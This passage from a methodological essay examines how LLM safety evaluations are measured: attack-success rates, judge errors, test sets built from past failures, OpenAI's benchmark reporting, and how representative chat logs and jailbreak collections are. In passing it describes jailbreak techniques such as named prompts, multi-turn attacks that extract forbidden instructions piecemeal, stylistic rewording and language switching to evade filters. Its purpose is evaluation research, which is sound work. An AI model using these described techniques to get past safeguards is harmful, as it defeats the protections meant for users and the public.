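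The chance of at least one judging error grows with the number of attempts, just as the chance of a successful attack does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) warns that results vary more at high budgets, because both the model and the grader have to perform correctly in every attempt. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success in 98% of 392-try attacks on a model that never fails.

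### Testing by expected use and testing for faults

Software engineers faced a similar choice long before chatbots. In his 1993 article *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering*, John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories explained how to test a program according to its expected use. An operational profile lists what users do with a system and the probability of each action. These probabilities correspond to the *w*ₖ in the formula above. Testers choose test cases in the same proportions, so the share of tests that fail estimates the share of uses that will fail.

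Other testers look for faults by trying unusual inputs, boundary values and whatever has broken similar programs before. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998), Phyllis Frankl, Richard Hamlet, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini called this debug testing and compared it with operational testing, which draws random inputs from the operational profile. They wanted to know which approach leaves a program more reliable once programmers have repaired everything the tests found. They pointed out that debug testing gives no defensible estimate of how reliable the program is afterwards.

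In a simple model of this kind, fault *i* causes a failure in a fraction *q*ᵢ of ordinary uses, and each test has a chance *d*ᵢ of exposing it. After *T* independent tests, with perfect repairs, the expected failure rate in use is

Σ *q*ᵢ(1 − *d*ᵢ)ᵀ

In operational testing, *d*ᵢ equals *q*ᵢ, because tests resemble uses. Debug testers hope to make *d*ᵢ much larger.

A program might have two faults, one that causes a failure in a thousandth of uses and another in a millionth, for a total of about 1,001 failures per million uses. A thousand operational tests have a 63% chance of exposing the common fault, and if exposed faults are removed, the expected rate falls to about 370 per million. A debug tester who is certain to expose the rare fault but cannot expose the common one would still leave 1,000 failures per million uses. If each debug test instead had a 1% chance of exposing the common fault,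 a thousand of them would almost certainly remove it, and debug testing would reduce the failure rate far more than operational testing. Frankl and colleagues likewise found that each approach is better in some cases and neither is better in general.

Most red teaming resembles debug testing. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much of it is not meant to produce measurements, since a single example proves that a dangerous response is possible and gives developers something to fix. They object to treating the share of successful attacks as a measurement without first saying what it measures.

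The comparison with ordinary software has limits. Programmers can often fix one faulty line without changing the rest, but further training to stop one bad response may change a model's behaviour elsewhere. Also, in Musa's scheme people use an operation because they need it, whether or not it contains a fault, while people who want forbidden output look for inputs that work and may pass them on. For hostile inputs, *w* therefore depends partly on *f*, and a weakness absent from last month's traffic can become common next month. This is a good reason to look for faults that an operational profile would leave out.

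### Tests built from a model's own failures

A test set made from a model's past failures has a further problem. Imagine a model that is given 100,000 prompts and fails half the time on each of 1,000 difficult ones and 1% of the time on each of the other 99,000. One run produces about 1,490 failures, 500 on difficult prompts and 990 on easy ones. The evaluator keeps those 1,490 prompts as a hard test set.

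When the same model takes this test, it fails on about 250 of the difficult prompts and ten of the easy ones, or 17% of the set. Its score has risen from zero to 83% with no change to the model. This is regression to the mean, which occurs here because the evaluator selected prompts partly on the basis of chance failures that do not repeat. In general, if the model's chance of failing on prompt *i* is *p*ᵢ, its expected failure rate on the selected set is Σ*p*ᵢ² / Σ*p*ᵢ, where both sums run over all the original prompts.

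An evaluator can remove this effect by running the old model again before comparing it with a new one, but the new model still has an advantage. Suppose the new model is as unreliable overall as the old one, but its 1,000 difficult prompts are different ones, scattered at random among the 100,000. It will fail on about 1.5% of the test set, compared with 17% for a fresh run of the old model. It looks more than ten times as safe, though users of the two models would see equally many failures. Real models share many weaknesses, so the actual advantage should be smaller. Some of the improvement on such a set may also be genuine, but an evaluator cannot tell how much from the score alone.

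Researchers studying language understanding had already found that a test is unfair to the model used to select its examples. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models in turn to filter four datasets. They trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of each example, then discarded the examples that enough of those classifiers got right. On one dataset, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

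The filtered tests were harder, but the ranking of models changed with the choice of filtering model, partly because scores were so close that a few answers could move a model several places. Models that came from the same base model as the filter did especially badly. Two datasets that people had written to fool a model showed signs of the same unfairness, though two are too few for a firm conclusion. Phang and colleagues also found that filtering kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators had disagreed about the right answer. The same could easily happen in safety testing, where a conversation may enter a set of "failures" because the model was at fault, the policy was unclear or the judge made a mistake.

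OpenAI acknowledged the effect in the GPT-6 Astra card. The company had language models write attacks intended to defeat earlier GPT models, then ran several generations of model on them. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI called expected because the prompts had been designed against earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that had not supplied any of the training data. This helps to show that Astra had learnt more than the attacks in its training, but the older models were still at a disadvantage.

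A test whose prompts were not chosen for past failures can help separate real improvement from this advantage. OpenAI measured GPT-5.5 Instant's factual errors on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong, on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, and on a set representing production conversations that depend heavily on facts. The new model made fewer errors than GPT-5.3 Instant on all three sets. The third result is the most persuasive because OpenAI did not describe choosing those prompts for past failures.

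### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI's descriptions of the Production Benchmarks, its main published tests for disallowed content, show how a change in wording can change the apparent target population. OpenAI introduced the tests in July 2025, in the system card for *ChatGPT agent*, because recent models scored almost perfectly on an older test. It described them as more challenging, with conversations "representative of production data". It repeated that phrase in the GPT-5 card that August but added that the set was "designed specifically to be more challenging".

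Those descriptions are hard to reconcile if "representative" means typical. A reader who noticed only the first might take a score of 0.90 to mean that one production conversation in ten ends in a disallowed response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) rules out that reading. OpenAI now describes the conversations as "representative of challenging examples from production data" and explains that it built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. It adds, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

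The caveat appeared before GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* of October 2025 and again in the GPT-5.2 card. The addendum describes the evaluations as new, so the contents of the set may have changed along with the description. OpenAI kept the caveat in the Astra card of September 2026, and wrote separately that its tests for users under 18 should not be read as estimates of how often problems occur in typical use.

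The addendum also shows why selection makes such scores hard to interpret. OpenAI compared the August version of GPT-5 with an October update, and most scores rose. The score for sexual exploitation went from 0.785 to 0.910. The August version existed when OpenAI published the new tests, so its failures may have influenced what went into them. If so, the October version had an advantage apart from any real improvement, and readers can't separate the two using the published scores.

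Newer models do not always score higher, however. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.703 on gore, down from GPT-5.3 Instant's 0.867, and 0.806 on sexual content, down from 0.857. OpenAI found both declines statistically significant. So either any advantage from selection was too small to offset the decline, or GPT-5.3 Instant had the same advantage.

OpenAI now also estimates failure rates on data closer to ordinary traffic. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took recent conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 466 violations per million outputs. Such estimates may not match behaviour after release, but they aim to measure the failure rate in everyday use.

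OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows that tests on challenging conversations and on simulated traffic can give different impressions of the same two models. On challenging conversations about sexual content, GPT-5.5 failed 5.6% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.2%, so Sol looked about the same or very slightly better. On simulated traffic, the forecast failure rate for sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, an increase of 40%. For gore, Sol's failure rate on the challenging set was much higher than GPT-5.5's, at 29.2% compared with 20.0%, but OpenAI found no statistically significant change in the traffic forecast. The company tested many categories at a lenient significance threshold without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the 40% increase may be partly due to chance.

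These figures also show that a score on hard cases is difficult to convert into a rate for ordinary use. For sexual content, GPT-5.5's failure rate on the challenging set was about 110 times its forecast rate in traffic, and Sol's was about 75 times, so no single divisor fits both models. OpenAI nevertheless uses one in its test for gender bias, which contains over 600 prompts selected because an older model, GPT-4o-mini, often gave biased answers to them. It considers these prompts about ten times as difficult as normal traffic and divides each model's result by ten to get the expected bias. The divisor may suit GPT-4o-mini, but a later model with different weaknesses could be much less biased on these prompts without being less biased in ordinary use.

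## When a collection can be called representative

OpenAI's later description of its Production Benchmarks is clearer about which conversations the tests represent, but no clearer about how the tests resemble those conversations. People use "representative" for several kinds of similarity, and a collection can have one without the others.

### Four meanings of the word

Suppose a log holds 100,000 conversations: 90,000 homework questions, 9,000 requests for stories and 1,000 jailbreak attempts. Someone who wants a representative set of 100 could match the log's proportions by taking 90 homework questions, 9 story requests and 1 jailbreak attempt. A random draw of 100 would have the same proportions on average, but a 37% chance of containing no jailbreak attempts. Another person might look for a typical conversation, which would be a homework question. A third might take equal numbers from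 each category so that none is missing.

*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces these meanings through the history of statistics and politics. It draws on the work of the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller, who also found that some authors call data representative merely to praise it.

In 1895, the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær proposed surveying a miniature of the population instead of counting everyone. According to *Sample representation in the social sciences*, his critics mainly objected that nothing justified generalizing from the part to the whole. Kiær pointed to the results of his own trial surveys. He compared a sample and its population to a small barrel and a large one. If their contents look alike wherever anyone has checked, the small barrel should be a good guide to the rest of the large one.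 Chasalow and Levy argue that no sample can match its population on every variable and every combination of variables. Someone therefore has to choose what to match. For example, if a model fails more often in some languages, a set of chats that matches the full log by topic but not by language will give the wrong failure rate.

Random selection doesn't require anyone to know which features matter. An unlucky draw can still be lopsided, but statisticians can calculate how far off it is likely to be. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman proposed applying the word "representative" to the method of sampling instead of the sample. Under the theory that grew from this work, items can have unequal chances of selection, as long as every chance is known and above zero. If item *i* had a chance π*ᵢ* of selection, and *y*ᵢ is 1 when the model fails on it and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

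(Σ *y*ᵢ/π*ᵢ*) / (Σ 1/π*ᵢ*)

An evaluator might take all 1,000 jailbreak attempts from the imaginary log but only 990 of the other 99,000 conversations. If the model fails on 50 jailbreak attempts and two other conversations, it has failed on 2.6% of the sample. But each of the other sampled conversations represents 100 in the log, so the estimate for the whole log is 250 failures, or 0.25%. This estimate is rough because most of it comes from two failures. Weighting the results in this way lets the sample support a conclusion about the log despite having a very different mix of conversations, but it can't correct for conversations that had no chance of being selected.

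A typical case can illustrate a population but can't show how often something occurs in it, and what counts as typical depends heavily on who chooses. Chasalow and Levy describe *Middletown*, a 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Helen and Robert Lynd. The Lynds wanted a city as representative as possible of American life. They also wanted one with few Black or immigrant residents, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city, and they left Black residents out of their results. Many readers still took the book as a description of the whole country.

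Coverage is the range of relevant cases in a collection, regardless of how common each one is. A collection that includes every category can show whether a model fails on each kind of case, but not how often it fails overall. Chasalow and Levy conclude that "representative" can rarely stand alone, so a writer has to say what the data represents and in what respect.

### Where recorded data falls short

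To judge whether recorded data are representative, a reader needs to know the target population, the sampling frame (the list or stream the items came from), how items were selected from the frame, and who declined to take part. The textbook *Bit by Bit* explains the frame using the *Literary Digest* magazine's poll before the 1936 US presidential election. The target population was everyone who would vote, but the frame was 10 million people, mostly from telephone directories and car registration records. Voters with neither a telephone nor a car were therefore unlikely to be in it. The poll failed publicly, and George Gallup, who was then promoting his own opinion polls, blamed the magazine for caring about the size of its sample instead of whom it represented.

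Social media data can go wrong at each of these points. *Social Data* (Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues, 2019) reviews several hundred studies that used such data, and its findings show the problems a researcher would face in using Twitter posts to learn what British adults think of a new law. Men and city dwellers were overrepresented among Twitter's users. Many people interested in a topic read about it but never post. Others delete their posts. One study found that about 2.4% of the tweets from one week in 2013 later disappeared, and that about half of the users had deleted at least one. Much research relied on a free feed of at most 1% of tweets, and comparisons found that it differed from the full stream. Searching by keyword can over-represent traditional media and misses people who discussed the law in other words.

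Some accounts belong to organisations, which ran about 5% of the accounts in one study of the #BlackLivesMatter hashtag and produced over 60% of the content in another study. A random sample of posts is therefore not a random sample of people. These faults matter less for some questions. Olteanu and colleagues point out that findings about how to order the photos on one photo-sharing site may not need to hold for any other site.

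In an older example, involving photographs, most of the trouble came from cleaning the data. ImageNet is a large set of labelled photographs long used to test image-recognition programs. Its makers gathered candidates through image searches, then paid crowdworkers to confirm that each picture showed what its label said. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images by following the same steps as closely as they could. They used the photo site Flickr, pictures uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and the original labelling instructions. Every program did worse on the new images, most by 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate one fell from 83% to 72%, though the ranking of the programs hardly changed. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidates, the programs scored almost exactly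 what they had on the original test.

They had tried to keep the difficulty equal by matching each image's selection frequency, the share of crowdworkers who agreed that it fitted its label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in this matching and explained it with coins. If you flip each coin in a large pile of fair ones ten times, about one in 1,000 will land heads every time. Those coins now have the same record as coins rigged to always land heads, but about half of their next flips will be tails. Similarly, some of the new photographs had high selection frequencies partly because a handful of crowdworkers happened to agree. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 people, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this, they estimated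 that only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

All of these photographs were real, and both test sets came largely from the same kind of source. But each set contained only pictures that had passed a check, so neither was a random sample of the photographs people take. A small, unintended difference between the two checks probably changed the scores by about eight points. The filters researchers apply to chat logs, such as removing refusals or unclear requests, could have effects just as large.

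### What WildChat is a sample of

WildChat is a nearly complete record of what users sent to one free service, apart from 14,743 conversations that Zhao and colleagues kept back for a separate benchmark. But treating those users as a sample of chatbot users in general creates problems.

The United States accounted for 21.6% of the conversations, Russia for 15.6%, China for 10.0% and Hong Kong for 4.6%. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia, China or Hong Kong, so many people there had a special reason to use a free substitute. The service needed no account, which probably attracted people who wanted to stay anonymous, but users had to agree to publication, which must have put off many with confidential work. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, a classifier sorted 61.9% under creative or assisted writing and only 6.7% under coding. The choice of models also depended on the organisers' budget,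 which forced them to suspend the GPT-4 version from July to October 2023.

At least one of two automatic tools flagged 10.46% of the users' messages as toxic. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were indeed toxic, so the figure may be reasonable for this service. It would be a poor estimate of how many messages to an office assistant or a school tutor are toxic. Of the messages that OpenAI's tool flagged, 88.5% were sexual, which fits a service that people used anonymously and mostly for writing.

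The unit of counting matters here, as it does on Twitter. A jailbreak known as Narotica appeared in the log more often than the better-known "Do Anything Now" (3,903 times against 2,337), but it came from fewer users (211 against 531, counted by internet address). An evaluator should sample messages to estimate how many bad responses a service will produce, and users to estimate how many people attempt a jailbreak. If the second estimate is based on messages, the most persistent people will dominate the result.

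Researchers still use these logs to stand in for current traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, uses ToxicChat as its main "deployment-like" source of harmless prompts and WildChat as an independent sample of real users. Data from the system under test would avoid the mismatch in users and dates, but it still has to be sampled properly. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) uses traffic from chatbots run by Singapore's public service. The researchers picked 770 harmless messages by hand and added 159 attacks written by a language model. The harmless messages came from the right users, but because they were picked by hand, each one's chance of selection is unknown.

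### Whether attacks have a population

The competition organiser whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed doubted that a set of attacks can ever be representative. He called the target "moving", because there will always be new exploits and new risks. Spelled out, the argument is that a representative sample needs a population, and attacks have no stable population because attackers adapt to defences, so calling a set of attacks representative is meaningless.

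Unlike a miniature or a random draw, coverage needs only a list of categories, not a population. Another interviewee considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published taxonomy of risks, and that claim makes sense even if nobody can say how common the attacks are. But the claim is only as good as the taxonomy, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that interviewees rarely questioned theirs. The number of labels can also mislead. An interviewee who had worked with BeaverTails, a set of malicious questions, said it listed over 100 harmful actions but many were rewordings of one another. The competition organiser also resorted to coverage, saying that the best anyone can do is cover as much of the space as possible.

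The attacks on a particular service in a particular month are a definite set of events, so a random sample of them would represent that month, even though attackers adapt. Similarly, a poll can represent the electorate on the day people answered it, even if voters later change their minds. *OllamaDrama* (2026) reports such adaptation in a honeypot, a set of decoy servers that posed as carelessly exposed language-model servers and recorded what visitors did. Some attackers tailored their methods to language models, altered prompts deceptively, or switched languages to get past filters.

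A sample needs a population but not a stable one, so the argument fails as it stands. A weaker version still holds, because evaluators usually want to know about attacks on a model they have not yet released, and those attacks don't exist yet. Last month's sample can represent future attacks only if attackers keep behaving in much the same way, and a new defence gives them a reason to change. Old attacks, like tests built from old failures, may therefore make a new model look safer than it is.

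### Stating a distribution, or sampling one

Chouldechova and colleagues offer a way round the missing population. Their probabilistic threat model puts the things they want specified into symbols: *s* is the success criterion, 𝒟 the probabilities of the harmful goals and 𝒞 the attacker's conditions. If *f* is the model, *P* a goal drawn from 𝒟, and τ the change that the attack makes to the request, the quantity to estimate is

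α = Pr[*s*(*f*(τ(*P*)), *P*) = 1]

A set of prompts can now be representative in an exact sense if it is a random sample from 𝒟. The definition also separates attackers' goals from their methods, so an evaluator can hold the goals fixed while letting the attacking program adapt to each new model. This answers much of the worry that attacks change over time, if goals such as fraud or explicit material change more slowly than methods. That seems likely, but it is an assumption.

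The difficulty is determining 𝒟. Suppose attacks succeed on 10% of requests about fraud, 20% about malware and 40% about weapons. With equal weight on each goal, the overall rate is 23%. If 60% of attackers want help with fraud, 30% with malware and 10% with weapons, weighting by those shares gives 16%, which describes those attackers better. An evaluator who doesn't know the true shares can report a rate for each goal and let readers apply their own weights. The requests tested for each goal must still be a fair sample of what people ask for.

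Experts could help to estimate the shares, but their knowledge is a different kind of evidence from the attacks they write. Chasalow and Levy describe a similar distinction in American farm statistics. From the 1860s the government relied on volunteers to estimate the crops in their area. It valued them for their good judgement, and they didn't need to resemble other farmers. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, farmers began to report only on their own farms, and the reporters' unusual ability became a source of error. A skilled red-teamer may likewise know a lot about what attackers want without being a typical attacker.

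The more direct solution is to sample real attacks. Kaur considers it more urgent to build the missing public collection of them than to enlarge the existing benchmarks. WildChat contains thousands of genuine jailbreak attempts, but they come from one service and many seek sexual material. The OllamaDrama recordings, published in September 2026, come from people who look for unprotected servers, who may want quite different things from people trying to trick a commercial chatbot. The researchers saw no attempts to gain higher privileges, but the servers were decoys whose credentials didn't work, so this is weak evidence of how often attackers would try elsewhere.

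JailbreakDB, the largest public collection of jailbreak prompts, represents the research literature more than it represents attackers. Introduced in *SoK* (2025), it pools 445,752 prompts from 48 sources, mostly datasets released with papers on attacks and defences. A method that can generate thousands of prompts automatically may fill much of such a pool even if no criminal has ever used it. The collection's size does not correct for its poor sampling frame, as was also true of the *Literary Digest* poll.

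AI companies have the best sampling frame, since they can see their own traffic. They still have to find the attacks in it, and a classifier will tend to miss the best-disguised ones.

### Whose behaviour the collections record

Zhao and colleagues found that English makes up 53% of the exchanges in WildChat, 78% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 92% in ShareGPT. A failure rate averaged over any of these logs would therefore depend partly on which service collected the log. Adversarial sets are mostly in English too. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reports finding no dataset that combined Italian, multi-turn conversations and labels for the type of jailbreak. An earlier set included Italian, but its makers had translated the prompts from English. Translated prompts test whether a model also refuses in another language, but the requests are still the ones that English-speaking writers thought of.

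The interviews include examples of why this matters. One researcher asked a model whether long phone use would harm their eyesight. The model gave a harsh, sarcastic warning in English, but in Chinese it dismissed the worry and encouraged them to continue. Another, working abroad, could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. A third, building a dataset about stigma, kept only those stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A model could pass a test based on that dataset and still insult people elsewhere in ways the team had not considered.

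Age is harder to examine. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues warn that harms to young people and migrants may go unnoticed if no prompts reflect their concerns. Researchers could reweight WildChat by country if they knew each country's correct share, but they can't pick out teenagers' conversations because the dataset doesn't record users' ages.

Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked on single-turn tests, in which the model receives one prompt and gives one response. Those who had studied longer conversations said that a model may refuse a direct question about making a bomb but give the instructions bit by bit to someone who hides the purpose over several turns. Existing collections of longer attacks can lack variety. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes one that consists mostly of attacks that give the model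 a persona, and another in which every conversation is exactly five turns long.

About 59% of WildChat conversations have only one turn, but the average is 2.52 turns, so about 60% of the model's replies followed at least one earlier exchange. Single-turn tests would therefore not represent most replies. Only 3.7% of conversations go beyond ten turns. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 37 of these, too few to study attacks that build up over many turns, so an evaluator would need to sample long conversations at a higher rate and weight the results to correct for this.

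## Coverage: what is missing from each kind of collection

A random sample of WildChat would mostly miss queries about self-harm, as well as long conversations. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) uses WildChat figures in which 5.93% of user queries concern sexual content and 0.05% concern self-harm. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 queries would represent the log well but have a 61% chance of containing nothing about self-harm. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark covers self-harm but does not represent how often people raise it. Its 24 prompts on suicide and self-harm make up 9% of the set, about 180 times the share in WildChat.

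### Harms, attacks and wordings

An adversarial set can cover many harms but only one way of asking for them, or many ways of asking for a few harms. Maple and colleagues therefore apply every attack to every hazard. Their eleven hazards still leave out specialised advice, which MLCommons includes in its general safety benchmark. They implemented twelve attacks but reported results for eleven, because their automated judge could not properly assess one based on content framing and deception. Every test is a single text message, so attacks that unfold over several turns, use images or target a model with tools are missing. Maple and colleagues say that they cover categories of attack, not every variant.

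Even within one cell of such a grid, results depend on how a request is worded. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 370 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, each in five wordings: the published wording, a paraphrase made by translating it out of English and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. No wording was the most dangerous for every model, and different requests failed in different wordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe help with 14.9% of the requests as published, and with 27.8% in at least one of the five wordings. On average, a single wording revealed 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five, and three wordings revealed about 85%.

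Those percentages apply only to these five wordings. Three of the four new ones went through the same Chinese translation software, and nobody has a list of all possible wordings to sample from. Larger changes of style can have a much bigger effect. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests in styles borrowed from the humanities, and the average success rate across 31 models rose from under 4% to over 50%.

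A model's replies to the same prompt also vary, so one refusal doesn't show that the prompt is safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 plain harmful requests to five fairly small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, it gave at least one harmful reply in 10,000 tries to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Judging errors also add up over 10,000 tries. But wrongly judging one in every 10,000 harmless replies to be harmful would alone have raised Olmo's second figure to about 63%, so the judge probably made this error much less often, at least on Olmo's replies.

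Collecting 10,000 replies to every prompt takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduced the number needed by sampling from a copy of the model that they had altered to misbehave more often. They weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, and counted each harmless reply as zero. The average of these values estimates the original model's failure rate. It matched the estimates from sampling the original model directly, with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples.

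### Checking a set against its own list

An adversarial set's coverage is easy to measure against the list of harms its prompts were written from, but the result shows little about what the set is missing. HarmBench, for example, was written from AI companies' policies. Even if such a set has prompts for every category in those policies, it will miss any harm that the policies overlook.

Comparing benchmarks with one another can show what each one lacks relative to the others. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) pooled prompts from several benchmarks, used a program to group them by meaning, and labelled the groups with an existing taxonomy. It found that one benchmark concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm. This method cannot reveal a harm that is missing from all the benchmarks, because there would be no prompts about it to group.

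Giving red-teamers no list doesn't solve the problem either, because someone still has to tell them what to do. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and found instructions ranging from a general request to make the model behave badly to a focus on a single risk with its own subcategories. In their experiment, changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. These estimates are rough because they come from only three kinds of harm and five models, but they support the researchers' view that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". An exercise may therefore find few harms of some kind because of its instructions.

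People outside the company may think of different harms than its own testers do. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which argues for public red teaming, repeats the criticism that in-house teams favour developers' categories of harm over those that users would name. Records of actual harm are another outside check. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 AI incidents involving children. The most common harms were to dignity, social identity and psychological well-being, and many depended on where and how people used the AI. A company might take a general model that passes standard tests and sell it as a companion app. Sending forbidden requests to the model alone would not reveal what happens to the app's users. Incident records also have gaps, because a harm is recorded only if someone notices it, connects it with AI and reports it.

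### A review of 210 benchmarks

Yu and colleagues sorted 210 safety benchmarks to count how many stay within predefined risks, based on whether people are aware of the risk being tested and whether they understand it. They classed 170, or 81%, as testing risks that are both known and understood, with methods such as fixed sets of jailbreaks. Another 33 test for new forms of an expected risk, such as by altering prompts automatically. Five test for problems that other fields have documented but safety testers tend to overlook, and two can reveal harms that nobody anticipated.

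The 81% figure is rough because of how Yu and colleagues chose the benchmarks. They searched conference proceedings and a preprint library for papers with "benchmark" and a term such as "safety" or "bias" in the title or abstract, then removed unsuitable papers by hand. They saw no new patterns after coding 160 benchmarks, and continued to 210 to make sure. This is a reasonable way to find out what kinds of benchmark exist, but it does not give a random sample for estimating how common each kind is. One author coded each benchmark and another checked it, but they don't report how often the two agreed. Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative.

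The search terms probably also pushed the figure up. A benchmark is usually a fixed test, and people who do open-ended red teaming may not call their work a benchmark. The review is therefore good evidence that few published benchmarks test for anything beyond predefined risks, but weaker evidence about safety testing as a whole. Moderate coding errors would not remove the imbalance. If a quarter of the 170 were misclassified, 61% of the benchmarks would still test only known and understood risks.

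### Rare events in recorded data

A complete log can contain harms that no one has listed, because nobody chooses its subjects. Whether it does depends largely on its size. If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the probability that a random sample of *n* conversations contains no examples of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million, about the size of the first WildChat release, has a 9.5% chance of including an example. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million conversations, and someone would still have to find the failure among them.

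A sample can also indicate roughly how much it has missed. Under the Good–Turing estimate (1953), the chance that the next item belongs to an unseen category is about *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of categories seen exactly once and *n* is the number of items in the sample. If 300 topics appear only once in 10,000 conversations, about 3% of further conversations will be on topics missing from the sample. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea to categories with too few examples for a system to be reliable.

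Measured coverage depends on how fine the categories are. Pal and colleagues sorted recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting by activity alone gave 14 categories. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78, and a larger share of the same recordings fell into poorly covered categories. The same would happen to a chat log sorted first by topic, then by topic, language and length. Measuring the coverage of recorded data therefore also requires a list of categories, but nobody used that list to write the conversations.

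### What a clean result shows

Many tests find no failures at all. The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ also shows how much such a clean result rules out. Setting it equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05¹ᐟⁿ ≈ 3/*n*

If a test of n independent prompts finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were above this bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. Zero failures in 520 independent prompts gives a bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. Zero failures in a million conversations gives a bound of three in a million, which would still allow 30 failures a day on a service with ten million daily conversations.

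The bound applies only to the population that the prompts came from. For a random sample of a log, that population is the log. The 520 instructions in AdvBench have no clear population, because their makers did not draw them from a larger collection. As Kaur points out, finding no failures on a benchmark puts no limit on failures in deployment without some assumption linking the two. The model could fail on the inputs that the benchmark leaves out.

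Kaur also works out how many prompts a test needs to bring the chance of a clean result below 5%. The test needs 299 prompts if the model fails 1% of the time (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1) and 2,995 if it fails 0.1% of the time.

Kaur's other criterion compares two possibilities, that the model fails at rate *p* and that it fails at half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the first divided by its chance under the second:

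Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds that someone gave the higher rate before the test by Λ gives the odds after it. With 520 prompts and *p* = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a 44% chance. With *p* = 1%, Λ is 0.07 and that chance falls to 7%. The two formulas reproduce Kaur's sample sizes:

| What a clean result achieves | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% |
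|---|---|---|---|
| Had less than a 5% chance if the rate is *p* | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Halves the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Divides those odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Divides those odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A model that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure, and a model that fails 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance. A clean result on 299 prompts therefore shifts the odds toward the lower failure rate by a factor of only about 4.5.

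Skilled attackers can provide more evidence with fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a team's campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts to lower the odds as much at *p* = 0.1%. But if the team could also break acceptable models 85% of the time, a failed campaign would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The campaign counts as one trial even if the team sends a hundred messages, because the attackers choose each message based on earlier replies. Evaluators could estimate the success rate on unsafe models by trying the campaign on a model known to have the weakness, but Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report such a figure.

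### Prompts that fail together

These sample sizes all assume that the prompts are independent. Near-copies, which are common in AdvBench, tend to pass or fail together, so each extra copy adds little information. A standard correction gives the effective sample size as

*n*ₑff = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

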